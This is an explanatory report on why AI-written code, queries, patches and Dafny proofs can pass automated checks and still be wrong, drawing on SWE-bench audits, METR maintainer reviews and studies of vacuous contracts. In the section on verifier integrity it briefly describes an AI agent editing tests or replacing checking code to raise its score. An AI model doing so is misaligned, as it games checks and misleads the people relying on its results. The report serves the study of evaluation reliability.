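# Verifier incompleteness: why AI-written code, SQL and reports can pass automated checks and still be wrong

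## What an automated check decides

Verifier incompleteness is the gap between what an automated check tests and what the user needs from the output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write programs, database queries and research reports faster than people can read them, so another program often decides whether to accept an output. A compiler translates source code or rejects it. A test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A database executes a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases, or returns an error. A citation checker looks up whether a report's references lead to real documents. Each of these checks covers only part of what the user asked for, so an output can pass and still be wrong.

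A verifier, or check, is any automated procedure that accepts or rejects an output. Its acceptance condition is the exact property an output must have to pass. The intended task is what the user wants the output to do, including requirements that nobody wrote down. A verifier is incomplete when its acceptance condition leaves out part of the intended task.

Suppose a shop asks a coding assistant for a program that removes duplicate customer records and keeps the newest record for each customer. The test suite checks only that no e-mail address occurs twice in the result. A program that keeps the oldest record passes, and so does one that deletes every record. Both are accepted errors, meaning outputs that the verifier accepts although they fail the intended task. A test can also reject a correct program, which is then called a wrongly rejected output. For example, a test that compares the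 result line by line with a stored list rejects a program that returns the right records in a different order, even though the order doesn't matter to the shop.

| | Output fulfils the intended task | Output fails the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | Rightly accepted | Accepted error (false positive) |
| Verifier rejects | Wrongly rejected output (false negative) | Rightly rejected |

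A test suite can accept wrong output if it omits a requirement, and reject correct output if it adds an unnecessary one. The same suite can have both faults. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes examples of the second fault, including tests that exercise functionality unrelated to the task description and tests that hard-code a typo as the expected output.

Whether verifiers more often accept wrong work or reject correct work seems to depend on who built them and how people looked for the errors. *Veritas* (2026), which audits the official verifiers of benchmarks for AI agents, found both kinds of error, but the verifiers were more often too lenient. One of them, for a survival analysis (a statistical study of the time until some event), searched the analysis script for five text patterns, and a single line of code that never runs could satisfy it. Verifiers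 written by language models tend to be too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which compared 19 models at writing verifiers, the verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and correctly rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. On one class of tasks, the verifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the attacks in the benchmark's test, but they also accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

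*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 verifier defects in a single suite of coding tasks, including 24 false negatives (correct work rejected) and 2 false positives (wrong work accepted). In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. They may have found more false negatives partly because of how they tested the verifier. One of their safeguards was to run a reference implementation through it. Since that implementation is known to be correct, this test can only reveal wrongful rejections, and finding wrongful acceptances requires testing the verifier on wrong outputs.

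### Sound, complete and incomplete

This report uses "incompleteness" differently from formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs mathematically. *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) gives the usual definitions, in which a sound analysis never accepts an incorrect program and a complete analysis always accepts a correct one. Under those definitions, a check that passes wrong code is unsound, not incomplete.

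Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025) use "completeness" in this sense in *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*. They tested Boogie, a verifier that other verification tools use as a middle layer. They generated three million random programs in a small subset of Boogie's language, executed each one according to formal rules, ran it through Boogie and looked for disagreements. In 65,332 cases, about 2%, the disagreement indicated a completeness failure, meaning that Boogie failed to verify a correct program.

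"Verifier incompleteness" means that the list of requirements is incomplete, which leads to accepted errors. Let D be the set of outputs that fulfil the intended task and P the set of outputs that pass. The verifier is sound for the task if P lies inside D, and complete in the formal-verification sense if D lies inside P. Removing a requirement from the acceptance condition can only enlarge P, and any output this adds from outside D is an accepted error. An incomplete list therefore makes the check unsound when soundness is measured against the intended task rather than the written condition. Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, similarly calls the corresponding property of formal contracts "specification completeness" and describes its absence this way: "The proof is valid; the contract is missing a requirement."

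The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are used even less consistently. Bertrand Meyer, an emeritus professor of software engineering at ETH Zurich, argues in Communications of the ACM that people who discuss program analysis should drop them. A wrong program that passes is a false positive if the tool looks for good programs, but a false negative if it looks for defects. Papers use both conventions. *The Verification Horizon* counts an incorrect solution that passes its tests as a false positive, whereas *Towards security defect prediction with AI* says that a sound analysis, which never lets a wrong program through, "yields no false negatives".

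Whether a verifier is sound depends on a prior decision about what it is for and which results are desirable. Meyer shows this with an analyser that looks for dead code (code that can never run) and wrongly reports a reachable line as dead. In a style checker, this is a false alarm, which makes the analyser incomplete. In an optimising compiler, which deletes dead code, the same error makes the analyser unsound, because the compiler will remove something the program needs.

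### Failures of running, of specification and of integrity

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers the operation of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. It lists three conditions that an executable check depends on.

The reliability of an automated check's result depends on execution reliability, specification adequacy and verifier integrity. Execution reliability is whether the check runs properly. A correct program can fail its tests for reasons unrelated to the program, such as a missing software library, an expired time limit or an outside service that is down, and anyone who takes that failure as evidence that the program is wrong is misled. Specification adequacy is whether the acceptance condition captures the task. Verifier integrity is whether the check is free from tampering. An AI agent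 that can edit files may be able to change the tests or replace the code that does the checking. Such interference is one route to reward hacking, where a trained system raises its score without doing the task any better.

Verifier incompleteness occurs when a check's specification is inadequate, and it can persist even when the check runs perfectly and nobody has tampered with it. The line of dead code that satisfied the five text patterns met the condition as written, without any tampering.

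The Qwen Team's pipeline turns pull requests (changes that programmers propose to a shared code base) from the code-hosting site GitHub into training tasks, each with a verifier built around the tests that came with the original fix. The pipeline keeps a verifier only if it fails on the code before the fix and passes on the code after it. This validation step establishes that the verifier runs and can distinguish one broken state from one repaired state. As *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges, it does not establish that the tests match the instruction. It also does not test the verifier on any of the partial or mistaken fixes that a model might write.

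### Why no general method closes the gap

Automated checks can miss errors partly because users do not state everything they want. According to *The Verification Horizon*, people often cannot spell out their intent until a counterexample exposes an omission. The shop's staff, for example, would not think to write "do not delete all our customers" until a program had deleted them. In the GitHub tasks, the real requirements may depend on offline discussions, old project conventions or the maintainers' expectations, and some instructions refer to private chat threads that the model cannot open. A verifier derived from the written instructions has the same gaps.

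Even if somebody wrote down everything a program must do, checking the program would still face a limit from the theory of computation. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does when it runs, such as whether it returns the right answer on all inputs. Whether the source text contains a loop is a syntactic property, which is easy to decide. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct yes or no for every program.

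No infallible checker can tell, for every program, whether it computes the square of its input. To see why, suppose one existed. For any program *a* and input *i*, we can build a program *t* that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result, and then returns *n* squared. If *a* eventually stops on *i*, then *t* computes squares. If *a* runs forever, *t* never returns anything. Running the checker on *t* would therefore reveal whether *a* stops on *i*. But Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can answer that question for all programs, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument rules out an infallible checker for whether a program computes the monthly payroll correctly.

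This result rules out only an algorithm that is right about every program, which is less than people often assume. The property can still be decided for particular programs, and Meyer gives two one-line loops for which anyone can see whether they end. The result also still allows checks that cover only a restricted class of programs or that may decline to answer. A type checker, the part of a compiler that catches attempts to add a number to a date, decides a property of the source text and rejects any program it cannot clear, including some that would never have gone wrong. Programmers can also attach a proof for a machine to check. Tools that may answer "unknown" can now determine whether code as substantial as Windows device drivers terminates. Running a program on fifty inputs with a time limit always yields an answer, though only about those fifty inputs.

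The theorem forces a general-purpose checker to accept some wrong programs, reject some right ones or sometimes give no verdict. It is easy to avoid one kind of mistake entirely, since, as Meyer points out, a checker that rejects everything never accepts an error. He prefers false alarms to missed errors in principle, but writes that in practice "false alarms kill an analyzer", because programmers stop reading the warnings. People who build checks therefore have a lasting reason to make them more lenient.

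A line or two of code could catch the program that deletes every record by counting the distinct customers before and after it runs, so undecidability does not explain why the shop's test suite missed it. Rice's theorem also has little to do with a report whose citation does not support its claim. In such cases, the acceptance condition leaves out a requirement.

### What a pass is worth

The chance that a passing output is right depends on the generator (here, the language model that produces the outputs) as well as on the check's error rates. For example, a check might accept 98% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and be applied to 1,000 outputs from each of two generators. The stronger generator is right 60% of the time, so 668 of its outputs pass, of which 588 (88%) are right. The weaker one is right 20% of the time, so 356 of its outputs pass, of which 196 (55%) are right.

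| | Stronger generator | Weaker generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that pass | 588 of 600 | 196 of 200 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 80 of 400 | 160 of 800 |
| All outputs that pass | 668 | 356 |
| Share of passes that are right | 88% | 55% |

The check is identical in both columns. The weaker generator simply offers it twice as many wrong outputs to let through.

*Odds Law* (2026) puts the relation into one formula. Write β for the share of right outputs that the check accepts and α for the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Then

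odds of being right after a pass = odds before × β/α.

In the example, β/α is 0.98/0.20 = 4.9. The stronger generator's odds of being correct start at 600 to 400, or 1.5, and a pass raises them to 7.35, an 88% probability that the output is correct. The weaker generator's odds rise from 0.25 to 1.225, a probability of 55%. A pass leaves the odds unchanged if α = β and guarantees that an output is correct only if α = 0.

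Because α is in the denominator, a pass from a strict check can be stronger evidence of correctness than a pass from a lenient one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which collects measurements of verifier error, reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its ratio is 0.608/0.020, or about 30. Out of 1,000 outputs from the weaker generator, it would pass only 138, but 88% of those would be correct, the same share as with the lenient check and the stronger generator. It would also reject 78 correct outputs. Not all model-based verifiers are this strict. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, another language model used as a verifier produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.

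Retrying hides the difference between generators. Many systems regenerate until a candidate passes, so the user sees only candidates that passed. With the rates above, the stronger generator needs about 1.5 attempts on average and the weaker one about 2.8. To the user, the weaker generator seems only somewhat slower, but nearly half of what it delivers is wrong.

The fixed 20% is the weakest assumption in the example. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used language models to verify answers from generators of varying strength, and found that the wrong answers of stronger generators were harder to detect. A strong generator may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake, so its answer lacks the contradictions found in a weak generator's work. If α rose from 20% to 40% for the stronger generator, 748 outputs would pass and 79% of them would be right, not 88%. On these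 numbers, the stronger generator would still have an advantage, but a smaller one.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats α as a property of the individual wrong output. An average of 20% could mean that each error has a one-in-five chance of being accepted, or that the check always accepts one error in five and always catches the rest. Running the check once can't distinguish these cases, but running it twice can. If the verdicts are independent, a second run cuts the stronger generator's 80 accepted errors to 16, whereas if the check always accepts those errors, all 80 remain. The paper also argues for measuring α on the generator's own mistakes, since a verifier can be excellent on random errors and poor on the ones its generator tends to make. The 2.0% for AceMath-7B-RM is therefore somewhat suspect, because the wrong answers in that measurement were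 synthetic corruptions.

This arithmetic also assumes that someone knows which outputs are right, and the most familiar signals of acceptance are very weak evidence of that. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, write that "execution is only as reliable as the oracle attached to it", where an oracle is whatever decides that a result is correct. When code is simply run, the only oracle is the absence of an error message.

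| Signal | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | The source text obeys the rules that the compiler enforces, such as grammar and types | Whether the program does what the user asked |
| The code or query runs | It finished without a reported error, on this input or database and in this environment | Whether the result is right, and what happens with other data |
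| The claim carries a citation | A reference stands beside the claim | Whether the source exists, and whether it states or entails the claim |

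## Code that compiles and passes its tests but is wrong

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list of whole numbers and keeps the order in which the numbers first appear. The assistant writes:

```python
def dedupe(xs: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

`set` discards the duplicates and the original order, and `sorted` then arranges the remaining values from smallest to largest. Given [3, 1, 3], the function returns [1, 3] instead of [3, 1]. It can still pass every check that software projects commonly run.

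### The ladder of checks

Parsing is the check that takes the least compute. A parser compares the text with the language's grammar, which rules out unclosed brackets, unfinished statements and sentences of explanation left among the code. If the assistant had misspelled the variable and written `sorted(set(x))`, the parser would have accepted that too, because the code is grammatical even though the function has no `x`.

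A type checker would report the missing `x`, and it would reject a function that returns text when its first line declares a list. It accepts `dedupe`, which takes and returns a list of whole numbers, as declared. It would also accept a function that always returned an empty list.

Compiling catches more errors in some languages than in others. A C++ compiler parses and type-checks the program, and the compiler or linker reports an error if the program calls an undefined function. Python also compiles a file before running it, but that step checks little beyond grammar. Even in C++, code with plain mistakes can compile. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) shows a program that counts the rounds of a loop in a variable of type `int`, which holds values up to about 2.1 billion. The program compiles, but for large inputs the loop runs more often than that and the counter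 overflows.

Running a program without a crash rules out errors such as a missing file or a division by zero, but only on the path that run took. `dedupe` doesn't crash on any ordinary list of whole numbers, but it returns the wrong list. In C++, even a serious fault may not cause a crash, because a program can read past the end of an array and continue with whatever bytes are there.

Static analysis searches source code, without running it, for patterns that often indicate bugs, such as reading a variable before it has a value. An analyser does not flag `sorted(set(xs))`, because the expression is common and safe, and it would be correct if somebody wanted a sorted list without duplicates.

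Unit tests are the first check on this ladder that compares a result with what someone expected.

| Input | Wanted | `dedupe` returns | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | passes |
| [7, 7, 7] | [7] | [7] | passes |
| [] | [] | [] | passes |
| [3, 1, 3] | [3, 1] | [1, 3] | fails |

Many people would think to test `dedupe` on a typical case, a list of identical numbers and an empty list, and it passes all three. It is right whenever the numbers first appear in ascending order. If a list holds *k* different numbers in random order, the chance of that is 1/*k*!, which is one in two for two numbers and one in 120 for five. One random list with five different numbers would therefore almost certainly expose the error, even though a dozen neatly ordered hand-written lists might not.

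Coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, doesn't reveal the error here, because running the function on [1, 1, 2] already executes its only line. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about larger programs, where a test can run a changed statement without checking the behaviour that the change affected. More inputs don't always help either. If the test checks only that no number occurs twice in the result and that every number from the input is still there, `dedupe` passes on every list.

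If the assistant writes both the code and the tests, the same misreading can affect both. A model that misread the request as "a sorted list without duplicates" would expect [1, 3] for [3, 1, 3], and its test would reject the correct function. Wu and colleagues tested patches for 449 repair tasks. Of the patches that passed generated tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o failed the benchmark's own withheld tests.

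The strongest of these checks is the project's whole test suite, which developers have often built up over years. It catches changes that break any behaviour its tests cover. If a web shop already used `dedupe` to list a customer's recent order numbers, newest first, and a test checked that sequence, the suite would catch the sorting. But if `dedupe` is new, the suite's only tests for it are the ones that came with it, and it passes them.

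### Four kinds of check on the same C++ programs

Mahmud and colleagues ran several of these checks on 8,918 programs and compared the results. They took 851 tasks from CodeContests, a public collection of programming-competition problems from 2021. Three open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, each wrote three programs per task. For comparison, the researchers included up to two human solutions per task that the competition site had accepted.

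Every program went through a compiler and two static analysers, cppcheck and clang-tidy. If the program compiled and its task had public tests, it also ran on those tests, once normally and once with sanitizers. Sanitizers are instructions the compiler adds to make a running program report an invalid memory access or an overflow as it happens. The last check was ESBMC, a bounded model checker. It turns a program into logical formulas and searches all possible inputs for a violation, but follows each loop for only a fixed number of iterations, in this case ten.

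| Check | AI programs | Human programs |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 91.1% | 98.2% |
| Passes all public tests (of programs that ran at least one) | 19% | 75% |
| cppcheck reports a weakness | 38.3% | 45.1% |
| clang-tidy reports a likely bug | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Sanitizers report an error (of programs that compile) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC reports a violation (of programs it could decide) | 56.9% | 60.1% |

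The AI and human programs differ by seven percentage points in how often they compile and by 56 in how often they pass the tests. For these models, successful compilation is very weak evidence that a program is correct, since four out of five AI programs that compiled and had tests failed at least one. The competition site had accepted all the human solutions, so the quarter that failed a test probably includes some that the tests wrongly rejected, perhaps because a problem allowed several right answers or a time limit was tight.

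Whether the AI code looks less safe than the human code depends on the check. cppcheck gives warnings at similar rates for both, and after adjustment for program length, AI programs have lower odds of a warning. The sanitizers flag AI programs 3.6 times as often as human programs, partly because AI programs fail more tests. After adjustment for test results and task difficulty, the odds of a sanitizer error are still 2.15 times as high for AI programs (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03). With ESBMC, the odds of an error are lower for AI programs, at 0.75 times those for human programs.

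The ESBMC result deserves the least weight. The tool reached a verdict on only 39.9% of the programs, and it assumes that any input is possible. In one program it found an overflow that occurs only if a count read from the input equals the most negative number an `int` can hold, a value that contest problems normally exclude.

"Ladder" is also slightly misleading, because a program can pass a more elaborate check and fail a simpler one. Among programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 programs were flagged by both. For the program with the overflowing counter, ESBMC checked ten iterations of the loop and reported success, while a sanitizer caught the overflow on three of the eight test inputs.

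Some programs passed every test but still triggered a sanitizer: 14 of 764 AI programs and 27 of 748 human ones. The sanitizers ran on the same inputs as the tests, so these programs printed the right answers while doing something that C++ leaves undefined. The tests compared only the printed output and didn't check for invalid memory access. The human rate is higher, but this probably means little because the AI programs that pass everything are a small and selected group.

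The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about larger proprietary ones. Competition programs are also short and self-contained. Most of the evidence on changes to real software comes from a benchmark called SWE-bench.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request that resolved a real issue, either a bug report or a feature request. The AI system receives the issue text and the project as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of edits to the code) without seeing the tests that will grade it. The benchmark then applies the patch, adds the tests from the original pull request and runs them.

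SWE-bench counts an issue as resolved if the patched code passes every test on two lists. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so they show whether the reported problem is gone. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after that fix, so they show whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench checks for broken behaviour by running only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch that damages another part of the project can therefore pass, even if the project has a test for that damage.

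Researchers mostly report scores on two subsets of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 fairly self-contained tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, chosen after OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen out those whose vague descriptions or overly specific tests could cause correct solutions to be rejected. The review wasn't aimed at tests that accept wrong solutions, though the name "Verified" may suggest otherwise. According to Wu and colleagues, a later OpenAI audit still found over-strict tests, which were tied to one particular implementation. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for more of them by relaxing suspect tests and regrading patches that had failed.

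### Passing patches that are wrong

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, written by three systems: CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. When they ran each project's entire test suite, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a functional test that the developers' fix passed. One patch changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an old format, and the result was no longer compatible with Django's existing decoding function. SWE-bench doesn't run the file that contains the test for that function. Running the full test suites lowered the three systems' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points, and benchmark maintainers could do the same without writing any new tests.

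Next they looked for errors that the full test suite also misses. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with either the AI patch or the developers' fix (the reference) but fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times under each patch to remove unstable ones. PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 AI patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference. The full test suite had caught only 45 of these.

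A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not tell for the other 51. In a typical undecided case, saving a figure to a file in the plotting library Matplotlib caused an error. The AI patch and the reference both fix the error, but when the figure is loaded again, its drawing surface is accessible with the reference and empty with the AI patch. The issue doesn't specify which behavior users need.

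The 22 incorrect patches went wrong in these ways:

| What the patch did | Patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the issue and broke something else in doing so | 11 |
| Fixed the issue for some legitimate inputs only | 6 |
| Fixed the issue and added an unrelated, harmful change | 3 |
| Contained a plain coding error on a path that no test reached | 2 |

An example of the most common kind comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but a user reported that it also rejected the point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off. In that mode, the function that extracts the imaginary part returned a value that Python treats as true whatever the coordinates were. The developers changed the check to test explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check when evaluation is off. The error disappears and the tests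 pass, but SymPy now accepts points with imaginary coordinates in that mode, which the check was meant to prevent.

The AI patches more often did too much than too little. In 21 of the 77, the difference came from a change that only the AI patch made, and in 4 it came from a change that only the reference made. Unrequested changes by the AI account for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches. One patch for Django fixed the reported bug but also repeated a neighbouring line, which added duplicate entries to a list. Tests written for the original pull request are unlikely to detect such errors, because the developers had little reason to test behaviour that their own fix didn't change.

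Wang and colleagues extrapolate from their sample that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the three systems' scores by 6.4 points on average. That estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were incorrect, the estimate would be about 31%. The true figure lies between the two, and better tests alone can't narrow the range, because somebody would first have to decide what the software should do. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an earlier manual check with a result near the bottom of this range, in which 12.75% of 251 patches by an agent using GPT-4 were incorrect but had passed.

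Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks and ran them on the reference patches and on patches from dozens of coding agents. Where an agent's patch behaved differently from the reference, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were inadequate. They found 23 tasks with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified. One task is to make the plotting library seaborn handle missing data when it fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. In the original test, *x* and *y* are always missing together. An IBM agent's patch drops the missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then differ in length, so it passes this test but fails when only an *x* is missing. If one row lacked its *x* and another its *y*, the lengths would match, and the patch would apparently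 fit a curve to mismatched pairs.

On these tasks, the new tests showed that 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%) were wrong in Lite and 92 of 584 (15.7%) in Verified. These percentages cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so they are not error rates for all passing patches on either benchmark.

Yu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench sometimes misread its own test results. The benchmark extracts the names of passed tests from a text log, and when an entry ran over two lines, it could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. More than half of the tasks in both subsets had such errors in their test lists. Correcting them exposed 64 wrongly passed patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. This is a failure of execution reliability, because the fault was in the software that read the log rather than in the tests. With both corrections, the leading agent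 on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying with the runner-up, which fell from 54.2%. Losses of about a point matter little to a user, but they changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents.

These studies concern agents from 2024 and early 2025. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the tests on 85.0% of the 500 Verified tasks. For each passing patch, they had a language model search for a new test that the reference passes and the patch fails. After this search, only 58.2% of the 500 tasks still had a passing patch. The paper gives the loss as 26.8% of the passing patches, but 26.8 is the drop in percentage points across all 500 tasks. The loss was 134 of the 425 passing patches, or about 32%.

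Ma and colleagues treat each such test as evidence that the patch is wrong. That seems too quick, since Wang and colleagues could not decide two thirds of their cases. The 32% is better compared with the 29.6% of patches that PatchDiff told apart from the reference than with the estimate that 11% were incorrect. The two searches differ in method and strength, so the similar figures don't establish a trend, but they do suggest that this kind of disagreement has not become rare even though test scores are far higher. Wu and colleagues report that *SWE-ABS* (2026), whose tests were built to reject near misses, rejected a somewhat smaller share, 2,184 of 11,041 passing submissions (about 20%).

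### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers, the developers who look after a project, want a patch to be readable and follow the project's conventions as well as work. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how far maintainers' judgements differ from SWE-bench scores. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

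The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Some of those rejections must be due to noise or a change in taste, so METR divides each merge rate by 68%. For example, if an agent passes the tests on 60% of the tasks and the maintainers would merge 30%, the adjusted merge rate is 30/68, or 44%, and the gap between the two rates shrinks from 30 points to 16. Across the five models, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Those gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The division assumes that maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as good human ones, which nobody has checked.

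The 24-point gap doesn't measure how often the code was broken, because maintainers could also reject a patch for poor quality. They had to give a main reason for each rejection: the patch failed to resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its code quality was too low. Patches that don't work or that break other code are accepted errors however the task is defined. Patches rejected for quality are accepted errors only if the task was to write a patch the project could merge, rather than just to fix the bug. The SWE-bench tests were never meant to measure style.

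METR's chart shows that the reasons patches fell short vary by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches moved from failing the tests to falling short only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. The maintainers also rated how close each patch came to being mergeable. Counting every patch rated above 80% as a success leaves an unadjusted gap of 23.8 points. So roughly 11 of the original 35 points seem to come from patches that the maintainers rejected but considered nearly ready, and the rest from patches that needed more than minor changes.

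In everyday projects, maintainers also reject pull requests for reasons other than code quality. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined the discussions of 306 pull requests by AI agents and found that the most common reason for rejection was that the fix was no longer relevant, for instance because another pull request had dealt with the same issue. Poor implementation came second. Judging AI code by its raw merge rate on a code-hosting site would therefore overstate how much of it is bad. METR's staged review avoids this problem but is somewhat less realistic, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

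The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments and revise their code. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models can't pass review. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and each figure reflects the taste of one or two people. METR found some signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but the result weakened when it left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model at its release.

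The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued on X that even a two- to tenfold gap closes quickly if capabilities double every three to six months (The Decoder, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*). He may well be right about style, where a model can learn a project's conventions. This is less clear for the Matplotlib figure or the SymPy point, where neither the issue nor the tests state the requirement and a more capable model would have to infer it or ask.

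## Programs and theorems proved against too weak a statement

Proofs are the strongest automated check available because they cover every input, including those no tester would think of. But a proof establishes only the statement someone chose to prove. A program verifier could prove that, for every possible list, `dedupe` removes all duplicates and loses no number, and the function would still sort its input. That statement doesn't require the function to preserve the original order.

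For a program, that statement is a contract. Its preconditions describe what the program can assume about its inputs, for example that a list isn't empty, and its postconditions describe what must be true of the result. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which turns the code and its contract into logical formulas and tries to prove them automatically, usually with hints from the programmer. Verus does this for Rust, and Nagini does it for Python. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and the proof, and a small trusted program checks every step.

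*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses as its example a Dafny method that looks for the number `x` in an array. With the variables renamed, its contract is:

```dafny
method Find(numbers: array<int>, x: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= numbers.Length
  ensures pos < numbers.Length ==> numbers[pos] == x
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> numbers[j] != x
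```

The method should return the first position of `x`, or the length of the array if `x` is absent. The three `ensures` lines are postconditions: the result must be between 0 and the length of the array, `x` must be at that position if it is inside the array, and `x` must not occur earlier. If the author forgets the last line, a method that always returns the length of the array verifies, because the middle line applies only to positions inside the array. If the author forgets the middle line instead, a method that always returns 0 verifies, because no position comes before 0.

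Both are close to a vacuous pass, where a check accepts an output because the stated condition is trivially true or the thing it should check is missing. Ordinary checks can also pass vacuously, for example when a test run finds no tests.

### What "verified" can mean

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties that a single "verified" label hides: the verifier accepts the program, the program's contract refers to the specification, and the specification accepts right results and rejects wrong ones. The paper's example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. The method's postcondition should use `MaxCorrect`, a predicate (a function that returns true or false) defined in a separate specification file.

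If the method has no postcondition at all, Dafny still checks that the method terminates and never reads outside the list, but it has no claim about the result to prove. A method that returns 0 verifies, however good the unused predicate is. The method can also use the predicate and still be wrong, as in this version:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) { result >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
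  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

On [5, 3, 7] the method returns 0 instead of 7. The postcondition still holds because 0 is not negative, and it holds for every other list too. The postcondition is also too strict. Dafny would reject a correct method, because the largest number in [-5, -3] is -3, which is negative. An adequate postcondition for non-empty lists requires that the result be in the list and that no number in the list be larger.

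Vempaty and colleagues wrote a short program that checks whether at least one of a contract's postconditions names a predicate or function from the specification file. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds per component, but it accepts a contract whose predicate is always true. It also rejects `ensures r == 2 * x`, which fully describes a doubling function without naming a predicate or function, so a missing reference doesn't prove that a contract is vacuous.

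They applied this check to a pipeline that Yue Li and colleagues published in 2025. In the pipeline, a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. To test it, they ran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of short programming problems. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts of programs that passed the tests. For HumanEval, those counts are from the extended test set, HumanEval+.

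| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts (of all attempts) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Has any postcondition (of accepted) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Postcondition refers to the specification (of accepted) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Fails tests (of accepted programs that ran) | 22% | 35% | 38% |

About nine in ten "verified" programs had no postcondition. The example in the pipeline's prompt also lacked one. It put the expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and tests only when the program runs, and the model probably copied that pattern. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric rather than the pipeline. Dafny proved the specifications it was given, but the 99.1% acceptance rate is almost no evidence of whether the programs return the right results.

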